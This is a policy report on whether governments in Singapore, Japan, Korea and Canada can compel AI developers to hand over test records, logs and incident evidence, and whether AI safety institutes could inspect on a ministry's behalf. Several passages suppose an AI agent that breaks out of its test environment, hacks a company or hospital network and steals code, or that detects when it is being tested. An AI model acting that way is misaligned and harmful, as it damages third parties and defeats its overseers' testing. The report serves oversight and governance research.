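| **Authority** | Personal Data Protection Commission (IMDA) | Commissioner of Cybersecurity | Police and other authorised officers | Commissioner of Online Safety |
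| **Trigger** | A complaint, or the commission's own decision to check compliance | Information about a cybersecurity threat or incident | Suspicion of a listed crime involving online activity | A report of a listed online harm |
| **Information demands** | Documents relevant to the investigation | Documents and answers from any person | Information from online services and owners of online locations | Information and documents, including from abroad |
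| **Entry** | After notice, or with a warrant | In serious incidents | Under general criminal procedure | None in the bill |
| **Orders** | Stop using data or delete it | Repair or disconnect affected computers, in serious incidents | Restrict access to criminal material | Remove material, restrict accounts; then block sites or remove apps |
| **Highest fine for a company** | S$1 million, or 10% of Singapore turnover if that is higher | S$5,000 for refusing documents, S$25,000 in a serious incident | S$500,000 for ignoring a direction; S$1 million, plus daily fines, for a designated online service that ignores an order to put safeguards in place | S$10,000 for ignoring an information demand; S$500,000 for ignoring a direction, plus daily fines |
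| **Does it cover model developers?** | If they handle personal data | If they hold relevant information | If they run an online service | If they run an online service |

#### Personal data

The *Personal Data Protection Act 2012* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2012) has the widest definition of a company, which includes organisations formed under foreign law and those with no office in Singapore. A foreign developer therefore can't avoid the law just by having no office there, though the commission would still need a connection between Singapore and what the developer did with the data.

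The law applies to a developer's training data and its users' conversations if they identify people. If the developer only processes a customer's data under a written contract, most duties fall on the customer, but the developer must still protect the data and tell the customer about a breach. If a bank used a foreign model to answer its clients, the commission would therefore mainly pursue the bank, even if the problem lay in the model.

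Under section 50, the commission can investigate without a complaint (LawPlayer's *Personal Data Protection Act 2012 s 50*). Its inspectors may enter premises without a warrant if they give two working days' written notice and explain the purpose of the investigation (ProteusCyber's *Power to enter premises without warrant*). Korea's officials ordinarily have to give seven days' notice. With a warrant, Singapore's inspectors may use reasonable force, search people and copy documents (ProteusCyber's *Power to enter premises under warrant*).

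A developer with S$200 million of turnover in Singapore could face a penalty of up to S$20 million for breaking its data protection duties, but a fine of at most S$100,000 for obstructing the investigation. A company that expects the documents to prove a serious breach may therefore find it cheaper to obstruct.

#### Cybersecurity

The Cyber Security Agency (CSA) enforces the Cybersecurity Act through the commissioner. Most of the Act's permanent duties fall on owners of critical information infrastructure, the computer systems behind essential services such as electricity, banking and healthcare. CSA's *Cybersecurity Act* explains that, after amendments in 2024, these owners must report more types of incident, including some in their supply chains. A hospital might therefore have to report an incident that began with its AI supplier, even if the supplier had no duty to report it.

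The amendments also let the commissioner regulate other classes of organisation, including major providers of digital infrastructure, such as cloud services and data centres, and bodies that hold sensitive information or perform a function of national interest. The second class covers only bodies incorporated or established under written law, so NTU seems more likely to qualify than a laboratory in California. Selling access to an AI model doesn't by itself put a developer in either class.

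The power to investigate incidents is much broader. Singapore's *Cybersecurity Act 2018* defines a cybersecurity incident as an unlawful act on or through a computer that harms or endangers the security of that computer or another one. The definition doesn't require criminal intent, and the affected computer doesn't have to belong to critical infrastructure. Under section 19, the commissioner can require any person, which can include an AI developer, to answer questions and hand over records relevant to the investigation.

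Section 20 adds stronger powers for serious incidents. An incident can qualify if it endangers an essential service or national security, or if it puts many computers or a lot of valuable information at risk. Officials can then order people to clean or disconnect affected computers. After giving reasonable notice, they can also enter premises where they suspect there is an affected computer. According to the legal publisher Legal Wires, section 23 lets the minister direct any person or organisation to take measures against a serious and imminent threat.

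The penalties are weak relative to the powers. Under the *Cybersecurity Act 2018* as enacted (Parliament of Singapore, 2018), a person who refuses to provide documents under section 19 risks a fine of up to S$5,000, up to six months in prison, or both. The maximum rises to S$25,000 or two years under section 20, and to S$50,000 or ten years under section 23. The prison terms might worry a local manager, but a company can't go to prison, and even the largest fine would hardly matter to a leading developer.

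#### Online crime

The Online Criminal Harms Act, in force since 1 February 2024, covers crimes such as scams and malicious cyber activity. Officials can direct online services to restrict what users in Singapore see and limit access to a service that does not comply, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Online Criminal Harms Act (OCHA) on 1 February 2024* (2024).

Section 48 lets police demand information from an online service if they reasonably suspect that someone has committed a listed offence through online activity. They can ask who owns an account and for "any other information to assist in investigations" (quoted in Legal Wires). The power also covers overseas companies and information stored overseas, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Online Criminal Harms Bill passed to enable authorities to deal more effectively*. A company can't excuse disobeying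 a direction on the grounds that a contract forbids it to comply (Legal Wires).

If a criminal used a public chatbot to run a scam, police could probably demand the conversations from the developer, because the chatbot is an online service. The developer's tests of an unreleased model are not connected in this way to any service used outside the company.

#### Online safety

Singapore has two sets of online safety rules. Under the older set, in the Broadcasting Act, IMDA issues codes of practice for large social media services and can order those services to block the worst material. MDDI pointed to these codes when Cai asked about Grok. They were relevant because Grok's images spread through X, which they cover. The older rules are unlikely to affect a developer that doesn't run a social network.

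Parliament passed the newer law, the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, in November 2025. Its commission opened on 29 June 2026, and some provisions that let victims sue took effect the same day, according to the Ministry of Law's *Online Safety Commission and Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore new Online Safety Commission launches on 29 June 2026* (2026) lists the five harms the commission handles first: online harassment, abuse of intimate images, image-based child abuse, doxxing (publishing someone's personal details to hurt them) and online stalking.

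The *Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill* (Government Gazette, 2025) named 13 harms and let the government add others by regulation. It covers images "produced by any means", which includes AI. It defines an online service as almost any service that lets people do something over the internet, so a chatbot might well qualify. The commissioner could act against a chatbot that spread sexual images of a real person, but an AI agent's ability to break into computers is not among the 13 harms.

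Parliament set a much lower fine for ignoring the commission's demands for documents than for ignoring its directions. A company that ignores a demand for documents can be fined up to S$10,000, whether it does so in Singapore or abroad, according to LawPlayer. One that ignores a direction, such as an order to take down an image, can be fined up to S$500,000 and a further S$50,000 a day after conviction (Viet Nam News' *Singapore Parliament passes online harms bill*). This difference makes sense for a law meant to get harmful pictures offline quickly. It would be a poor model for AI safety, where officials usually need the documents before they can decide what to order.

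### Why Singapore relies on existing laws

In May 2025 Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, rejected a "blunderbuss approach" to AI regulation and said she preferred to study particular uses and their risks. She said it was too early to know whether Singapore would need a general AI law (CNA's *Josephine Teo unveils enhanced Singapore AI language model*). That October, MDDI (2025) argued that many risks from AI agents were extensions of older problems, which existing laws on data, employment and broadcasting already covered.

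In its July 2026 answer, MDDI said the government would decide whether to legislate based on how people use the technology, what harm could follow and whether existing measures work. It gave the manipulation of candidates' images during elections, which Parliament has banned, as an example of a gap that needed a new law. Guidelines for banks and hospitals give regulators experience they can use if they write binding rules later.

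Waiting for evidence before legislating is less risky in Singapore than in Canada, where the AI bill lapsed, because Singapore's government can usually get a bill through Parliament quickly. The Online Safety Commission opened less than nine months after ministers introduced the bill to create it. But a law passed after an incident may come too late to obtain the evidence from that incident.

On 6 October 2026, Teo said the government asks frontier developers for information and for access to their models where appropriate, but does not require either, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*. Her reasons were that access to a model does not by itself give a full picture of its risks, and that a rigid requirement could lead companies to share less.

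The first reason is true, but if officials can't judge the risks from access to the model alone, that is a reason to ask for the developer's test results, incident records and logs as well. The second is stronger, since Singapore is a small market and a developer might launch elsewhere, but it applies mainly to a requirement to open every model for inspection. A duty to hand over records after a serious incident would barely affect ordinary cooperation. Singapore already imposes binding duties on foreign social media companies, and they still do business there.

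The cooperative approach produced an agreement within days. On 14 October, Anthropic opened an office in Singapore and signed a memorandum with MDDI. The two will hold technical exchanges on evaluating Anthropic's models for safety and security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore to evaluate AI models* mentions no promise to hand over records after an incident. It also reports that GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, is one of Anthropic's main investors and led a US$30 billion funding round in February. The state therefore has money at stake in a company it may need to investigate, though there is no sign that this has influenced its policy.

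Ministers' statements support the main objection to relying on existing laws. In May 2026 Lawrence Wong, the prime minister, said that existing legal frameworks were not designed for a world in which machines make consequential decisions (VietnamPlus' *Singaporean PM calls for balance between AI safety, innovation*). Teo wrote in September that AI would in time need something like the safety regime for civil aviation (The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Aviation regulators ask to see an aircraft's test results before any crash occurs. On 2 October Teo called developers' own safeguards important but insufficient (CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*).

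Singapore's four laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred, and only to certain kinds of harm. If a developer found before release that its model gives useful help with making a biological weapon, none of the four would require it to tell the government. At that point no data has leaked, no computer has been attacked, nobody has committed an online crime with the model, and there is no victim to report an online harm.

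The government may narrow this gap, but in October it had not proposed binding duties for developers of frontier models. Teo said it was studying stronger safeguards for essential services and other high-risk uses, including more rigorous testing, independently verifiable evidence that safety measures work, and stronger regulatory oversight. Such rules would probably bind the hospital or bank that uses a model. They could affect developers indirectly, because a bank that had to show its regulator that evidence would have to get some of it from its supplier.

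On 7 October Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Teo's ministry, said that if frontier models had caused harm, "we certainly welcome that they take responsibility" (CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*). This statement does not oblige developers to do so.

### The test case in Singapore

If a foreign developer's agent broke into a Singaporean company's network during a test, the Cybersecurity Act would be the most applicable law. The break-in would count as an incident because the agent had no authority to enter the network. The Commissioner of Cybersecurity would not have to measure the computation used to train the model, show that the developer had released the model or prove that anyone meant to attack. The Act would apply even if the agent took only source code, although a privacy regulator would then have nothing to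 investigate.

Under section 19, the commissioner could demand the logs of what the agent did. He could probably also demand the results of safety tests on the agent's hacking ability or its tendency to leave its test environment, because they would help prevent further incidents, which is one purpose of an investigation. The developer could lawfully withhold the results of tests on the agent's knowledge of biology, since they would not serve that purpose.

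The developer is abroad, and the Cybersecurity Act may not let the commissioner give orders to a company in another country, although it makes him responsible for responding to serious incidents inside or outside Singapore. The section on where the Act applies covers its rules for infrastructure and cloud providers but doesn't mention the investigation powers. The online safety law, by contrast, has a section on sending notices to people outside Singapore. A developer's lawyers would argue that Parliament could have put a similar section in the Cybersecurity Act and chose not to.

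If the developer had an office in Singapore, the commissioner could send the demand there, but this might not help much. When Anthropic opened its Singapore office, the 12 local jobs it advertised included posts in sales, marketing, recruitment and finance. Employees like these could truthfully say they had no access to the logs, which would be a reasonable excuse for not producing them.

A developer that refused would risk the S$5,000 fine (about US$3,900), which OpenAI earns in roughly six seconds at its 2025 revenue rate. If the agent had disrupted a hospital, the commissioner could use the powers for serious incidents, but the maximum fine of S$25,000 would still be slightly below Korea's. The commissioner's officials could enter premises with affected computers, most likely the hospital's. The minister could order the developer to shut down an agent that was still attacking, but using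 that emergency power to collect old test results would be hard to justify.

If the agent had copied personal data, the Personal Data Protection Commission could also open a case. The victim would have to report a significant leak. The developer would count as an organisation even without an office in Singapore. The developer might argue that it had never meant to collect the data, but that argument would be weaker if it had kept the data after learning of the break-in. The possible penalty of 10 per cent of its Singapore turnover would give it a stronger reason to negotiate than anything in the Cybersecurity Act. A developer with no sales in Singapore would face a maximum of S$1 million, which the commission might find hard to collect.

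The police could investigate under the Computer Misuse Act, which covers attacks from abroad on computers in Singapore. As in the other three countries, the difficulty would be showing that a person knowingly caused the unauthorised access. If they suspected a crime, the police could use the Online Criminal Harms Act to demand records from any online service the agent had used during the attack, such as a website where it stored stolen files. They could reconstruct part of the attack from those records, but would not learn what the developer's earlier tests had shown.

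## Could a research body inspect on a ministry's behalf, and should it?

A research body can inspect companies for a minister if a statute lets the minister delegate the work to it. Japan, Korea, Singapore and Canada already use outside or specialist staff in similar ways, for faulty heaters, hacked phone networks and unsafe toys. For AI, Singapore is the only one of the four where officials could clearly bring in the institute's researchers without a new law, and only after a computer break-in. It is less clear whether an institute should want this work, because developers could become less cooperative with it.

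### How entrustment works

Entrustment, in which the minister keeps the power and another body does the work, usually goes like this:

1. A statute gives the minister a power to inspect and sets a penalty for companies that refuse.
2. A second clause lets the minister assign inspections to another body. The minister tells that body which company to visit and what to examine.
3. The body's employees carry identification and show it on arrival. They must keep what they learn secret, and the criminal law often treats them as public officials if they take a bribe.
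4. They report their findings to the minister.
5. The minister decides whether the company has broken the law and issues any order. A company that disagrees challenges the minister's order in court.

The inspecting body gains no authority of its own. It can't choose whom to inspect, and it has no right to documents that the minister has no right to.

Such clauses are common in Korean law. The government's legislative drafting guide lists entry inspections, entrustment and the treatment of outsiders as public officials among the supplementary provisions that statutes often place just before their penalties.

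A lighter arrangement is for officials to collect the evidence themselves and ask specialists to read it. The specialists never enter the company, so the law only has to let officials share the documents and require the specialists to keep them confidential. This may be most of what a ministry needs for AI, since the evidence is mainly test reports and logs.

### Japan: from gas heaters to AI

Japan's National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE) investigates why consumer products catch fire or injure people. Like IPA, which houses Japan's AI safety institute, it is an incorporated administrative agency under METI. Article 41 of the Consumer Product Safety Act lets the responsible minister send officials to inspect the premises of manufacturers, importers and sellers, or have NITE inspect them. The minister specifies the place, and NITE reports back. Only the minister can then issue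 a hazard prevention order, for example to recall a product. Article 32 covers these orders for the product types that the Act regulates most closely (*Consumer Product Safety Act*, Japanese Law Translation, 1973).

NITE also receives information that Japan's AI institute does not. Companies must report serious product incidents to the Consumer Affairs Agency, and a METI notice requires them to report to NITE too, according to The In-House Lawyer's *Product recall/liability in Japan*. The Diet made reporting compulsory in 2006 after a scandal over Paloma gas water heaters, whose carbon monoxide had killed 21 people over about twenty years. Japan had product testers during those years, but no law required the manufacturer to report each death to the government. METI had heard about some of the accidents but had not connected them.

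The Diet would have to make several changes before the AI institute could do similar work:

- create a power to demand information or enter premises, because the 2025 AI law contains none that a minister could entrust;
- add a clause assigning inspections to IPA, the legal person behind the institute;
- add inspections to the tasks that IPA's own statute allows;
- decide who instructs the inspectors, since the Cabinet Office runs the AI law but METI supervises IPA.

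The Diet would also need to settle the inspectors' status, because IPA's employees, unlike NITE's, are not national civil servants. This is solvable, because since 2016 the government's cybersecurity headquarters has been able to entrust IPA with audits of certain public corporations, and the law binds the IPA staff who do them to secrecy. But sending IPA into a private developer's offices would be a much larger step than having it audit public bodies.

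Since December 2025, the product law has also required overseas businesses that sell regulated products directly to Japanese consumers to appoint a representative in Japan. A future Japanese AI law could include a similar rule, as Korea's already does.

### Korea: the team that searched SK Telecom

The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) is a public body that handles hacking and online security for the science ministry. Under Article 48-4 of the Network Act, the minister can demand records from a company after a serious intrusion and send a joint team of officials and outside specialists, including KISA staff, into its premises. Article 65 separately lets the ministry entrust KISA with demanding documents from online companies and inspecting them to check whether they obey the Act. KISA's inspectors have to show identification, as officials do.

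The hacking of SK Telecom, Korea's largest mobile operator, shows that specialists can help a ministry investigate but can't make up for a company's failure to report incidents or preserve evidence. After the company reported the intrusion in April 2025, a joint team under a ministry official spent about ten weeks checking more than 42,000 servers and found malware on 28 of them. A ministry without technical staff could hardly have done this. But the team also found that SK Telecom had reported the intrusion late and had never reported infected servers it discovered in 2022. The company had altered two servers after the ministry ordered it to preserve the evidence, which made a full forensic analysis impossible. The ministry said it would refer the matter to investigators.

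The institute's evaluators would have the same problem if a developer deleted an agent's logs before they arrived. A preservation order, backed by a penalty large enough to deter deletion, would therefore be worth having alongside any inspection power.

### Does the AI Basic Act already allow it?

In the Ministry of Science and ICT's current version of the AI Basic Act, Article 39 covers delegating authority and entrusting tasks, Article 40 covers the ministry's power to investigate developers, and Article 41 covers treating people as public officials when penalties apply.

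The ministry still cannot safely assume that it can send the institute to inspect a developer. Article 40 gives the entry power to the ministry's officials, and the institute's staff are employees of ETRI. Korea's Government Organization Act lets ministries entrust inspection work to outside bodies when it does not directly affect people's rights and duties. Entering a company's offices against its will clearly affects its rights, so the ministry would want a statute that names this task, as the Network Act does for KISA. Without equally clear wording, a developer could ask a court to annul an order on the ground that the wrong people had collected the evidence.

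While it considers the other proposed amendments, the Assembly could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that names Article 40 and the institute.

The harder problem is that the institute is not a legal person, so the ministry would in practice be entrusting inspections to its host, ETRI, which develops AI itself. KISA and NITE, by contrast, don't compete with the companies they inspect. A developer could fairly object to showing its unreleased model to employees of an organisation that builds competing technology. Separate management inside ETRI and strict secrecy would help, but the case for lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon's proposal to make the institute legally independent is stronger for inspections than for research.

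For now, the ministry could use the lighter arrangement, obtaining documents under its own powers and passing them to the institute's evaluators under a secrecy agreement. Article 12 already gives the institute the task of supporting developers' safety measures, but that is not quite the same as helping the ministry judge a developer, so a line in the presidential decree covering such help would be sensible.

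### Singapore: appointing one expert at a time

Singapore's Cybersecurity Act allows the state to enlist an individual expert without giving the expert's employer a new role. Under section 22, the Commissioner of Cybersecurity can appoint technical experts to help officers investigate a serious incident, including people from outside the public service who have suitable qualifications or experience. The Commissioner issues each expert an identification card, and the Act's secrecy rules apply to experts as they do to officials.

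The expert advises and the officer uses the legal powers. If an AI agent disrupted a hospital, the commissioner could appoint a researcher from NTU's Digital Trust Centre to explain the logs and identify what was missing from them. An officer would then demand the missing records, so the researcher would not have to demand them from a company that the centre might later want to work with.

This would need no amendment, only the researcher's agreement and presumably NTU's. But the commissioner investigates cybersecurity incidents, so he could not appoint an expert to examine whether an unreleased model helps with biological weapons. For that, Parliament would first have to create a power over AI safety, and could then copy section 22 almost unchanged. The expert would also have the same difficulty as the commissioner in reaching a developer with no presence in Singapore.

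### Canada: inspectors collect, analysts test

Under the Canada Consumer Product Safety Act, the health minister designates two groups, inspectors and analysts. Inspectors can enter places where companies make, store or sell consumer products and take samples. Analysts examine what the inspectors bring back and report on it. The minister can order a recall if he or she reasonably believes that a product is a danger to health or safety.

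Two other powers in the Act would be useful for AI. Under section 12, the minister can order a manufacturer or importer to carry out tests and hand over the results. Under section 14, companies must give the minister the information they have about a serious incident within two days, and manufacturers and importers must send a fuller report within ten. A government with equivalent powers over AI could order a developer to run missing safety tests as well as hand over the results of existing ones, and would not have to wait for the developer to report an incident voluntarily.

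Canada also uses inspectors from outside the government. Measurement Canada, part of the department that leads the AI institute (ISED), authorises private companies to examine petrol pumps and shop scales. So it would not be unusual for a minister to designate a scientist from the National Research Council or a university as an analyst.

But Parliament would first have to pass a law like the lapsed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, including its duties, its powers to obtain documents and its clause on analysts. Once it did, the institute's public servants at ISED could start inspecting without any change to their employment, so Canada's institute would be the simplest of the four to adapt.

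### Why a ministry would want the testers

Reading a model evaluation takes specialist knowledge that most ministries lack. If a developer reports that its agent stayed inside the test environment in all 500 runs, an experienced evaluator would ask whether the safeguards were switched on, how much time the agent had, and whether it could tell it was being tested. An official might file the report without asking these questions. The problem is worse in Korea and Japan, where career officials commonly change posts about every two years and may leave just as they have learned what to ask.

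The ministry has a right to documents but few people who can judge them. If it entrusted inspections to the institute, the institute's experts could review those documents, which they have no assured access to on their own.

The precedents partly support this. The SK Telecom team needed specialists to find the malware, and NITE's engineers can examine a burnt battery in ways that a METI official can't. But expertise doesn't guarantee that ministers will use their powers. The In-House Lawyer reports only four hazard prevention orders in the history of Japan's product safety law, including an emergency order from before the 2006 amendment.

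That number may reflect companies recalling products themselves once NITE has found the fault, because they know an order could follow. It may also reflect METI's reluctance to give orders to manufacturers it also wants to help. Both probably play a part, though the count of orders alone can't confirm this. Either way, a minister who had entrusted AI inspections to an institute could still ignore its reports. A duty to publish the findings, with trade secrets removed, would make ignoring them more embarrassing.

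### Would developers stop sharing?

The strongest argument against an inspection role is that developers share more with a partner than with a regulator. Kim Myung-joo, the director of Korea's institute, has relied on this argument since the institute opened. By taking on inspections, the institute could lose early access to models in exchange for a legal power that the ministry seldom uses.

KISA's experience gives this worry some support. It helps companies recover from attacks and also takes part in investigating those attacks, so a company that asks for help may prompt an inquiry into its own security. SK Telecom may have stayed silent about an intrusion in 2022 for this reason, although it may equally have wanted to avoid bad publicity. But the case also counts against relying on goodwill, because a company that hides an intrusion despite a legal duty to report it is unlikely to have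 reported it voluntarily.

What an institute could lose also depends on how much developers share with it now. Korea's institute had tested no unreleased model by August 2026, so it had little early access to lose then. It has more to lose since its agreement with Kakao. Britain's institute sees important models before release, so it would have much more to lose from the same change.

Canada solved a similar problem in aviation by separating investigation from punishment. The transport department used to investigate air accidents while regulating airlines. A judge, Charles Dubin, led an inquiry that recommended an independent investigator, and Parliament created one in the 1980s. Its successor, the Transportation Safety Board, can compel witnesses to give evidence and can search premises, usually with a warrant. It is not allowed to assign blame, and the law largely prevents anyone from using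 a witness's statement against that witness in court.

An AI institute on this model could obtain logs after an incident without fining anyone for what they showed. Engineers would have less reason to keep quiet, and the government would still learn what had gone wrong. However, some of the most revealing evidence could not be used to punish the developer. That limit seems worth accepting if an agent escaped from a test because of an honest mistake. It would be much harder to defend if the developer had known about the danger and ignored it, so police or a regulator would need their own way to get the records.

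### Research, secrecy and casework

Inspection could also change what the institute studies. An order that has to survive in court needs a test that gives the same result each time, while a test of agents may be worth studying because nobody yet knows how reliable it is. Managers would be tempted to put their best people on the tests that support orders. If the institute published the exact test that a ministry uses for enforcement, developers could train their models to pass it, but keeping the test secret would prevent other researchers from finding its flaws.

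Secrecy would affect individual researchers too. An evaluator who has read a developer's confidential logs can't publish them, and may struggle to prove that a later paper doesn't draw on them. This would matter most at NTU, where academics build careers on publications. Singapore's method of appointing one expert for a limited time confines the problem to that person.

The most immediate objection in Korea is that the institute has too few staff. A single investigation on the scale of SK Telecom's would occupy its six technical evaluators for months, during which they would have to stop testing models. NITE can combine inspections with research because it has several hundred employees.

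The institute is nevertheless taking on casework without any inspection power. According to 김, it plans to open an online portal, perhaps in early 2027, where people can report harm from AI and get information or a referral to the right authority. On 12 November it and the science ministry launched a group of 80 volunteers who report AI errors and dangers. The institute checks their reports, uses them in research and passes them to the companies concerned. Both schemes could give evaluators a better idea of what goes wrong outside the laboratory, but someone has to read the reports, and the public will expect replies.

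A legislature could limit the damage by letting the minister call on the institute only for serious incidents, funding each assignment separately, and reserving some posts for research. These rules would be more useful than a general promise to protect the institute's mission, because an urgent request from a minister nearly always takes priority over a long-term research plan.

### Can a ministry police an industry it promotes?

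Even an excellent inspection may achieve little if the minister who receives the report does not want to act. This is a particular concern in Korea, where the science ministry supports the AI industry, enforces the AI Basic Act and is responsible for the safety institute. ITIF described the Act as the first in the world to combine national strategy, industrial promotion and regulation, and argued that the combination magnifies both its strengths and its weaknesses. ITIF worries mainly that bad regulation will hold back the industry, while critics of the ministry worry that promoting the industry will weaken regulation.

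They have some evidence. In April 2025 the science minister reaffirmed that the government wanted minimal regulation, according to the US government's International Trade Administration (2025). When the ministry published its draft decree that November, civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry representatives complained that it would hurt competitiveness (Lee, 2025, *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, Hankyung). The day before the Act took effect, the ministry said it would investigate only in exceptional cases involving deaths, violations of human rights or damage to the nation (Digital Today, *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*). It might therefore not investigate an AI agent that broke into a company and stole its source code.

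Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, argues in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026) that the ministry wanted to extend its regulatory territory into AI and cared more about passing a law quickly than passing a good one. It also had to satisfy citizen groups and progressive lawmakers who wanted strict safeguards. Later, as the government put more weight on competing in AI, the ministry narrowed the Act through its own rules without asking the Assembly to amend it. In Park's view, those rules shifted the Act's protection from people affected by AI to users of AI products, including companies that fully understand what they are buying.

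If Park is right, the ministry was much less eager to use the power than to hold it. The ministry also funded his study, an example of how widely a promoting ministry's money spreads. Park acknowledges the funding and credits Korea's commitment to free speech. The ministry evidently tolerates criticism from academics, but an institute that relied on it for both money and inspection assignments would be in a weaker position to criticize it than a tenured professor.

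At least one lawmaker objected to the ministry's investigation power from the start, on procedural grounds. In December 2024, Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party complained that the clause had not been in the original text and that adding it in this way was undesirable, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. With more time, the Assembly might have asked whether this ministry was the right one to investigate.

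The most serious warning from Japan and Korea about entrusting inspections to another body comes from nuclear power. Before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of METI, which also promoted nuclear energy, and a specialist public corporation carried out some of the inspections. The Diet's independent inquiry, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, concluded in 2012 that the regulators had lacked independence and expertise. The Diet created a separate Nuclear Regulation Authority that year. The authority absorbed the specialist corporation in 2014, so the regulator came to employ its own experts.

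METI kept product safety, where NITE still inspects on its behalf. The conflict matters less there, probably because no government has based its economic strategy on a particular brand of household appliance. AI is closer to nuclear power in this respect. The Japanese and Korean governments both plan to spend heavily on domestic AI, so a minister who ordered a national champion to withdraw its best model would undermine the government's own investment. The ministry might have less sympathy for a foreign developer, unless it needed that developer's models or data centres.

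The usual objection to a separate regulator is that it takes too long and costs too much. Japan's nuclear authority opened quickly, eighteen months after the accident, but an existing agency and the disaster itself sped things up. Online harms are a closer comparison to AI, and in 2024 Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer estimated that the bodies proposed in an earlier online harms bill would cost about C$200 million over five years and eventually employ 330 people. That is four times what the government promised its AI safety institute over the same period. A new AI regulator would also compete with the institute for the few people who can do the work, and in Korea it might have almost no developers to regulate at first.

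Governments could instead give the power to an existing regulator that does not promote AI. In Korea, DLA Piper expects the privacy commission, the media regulator and the competition authority to keep handling AI problems in their own fields. Each could ask the institute for help when a case depended on how a model behaves. This would cost little and could start soon, but none of the three has a mandate for dangerous capabilities, so the Assembly would have to give one to one of them.

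A country can take enforcement away from the ministry that promotes a technology and still keep a specialist institute, as Korea did with nuclear safety. Until 2011, the science ministry of the day regulated nuclear safety while also supporting nuclear research. The government then moved regulation to a separate Nuclear Safety and Security Commission. The Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety, whose engineers had done the technical inspections for years, continued to do them for the commission.
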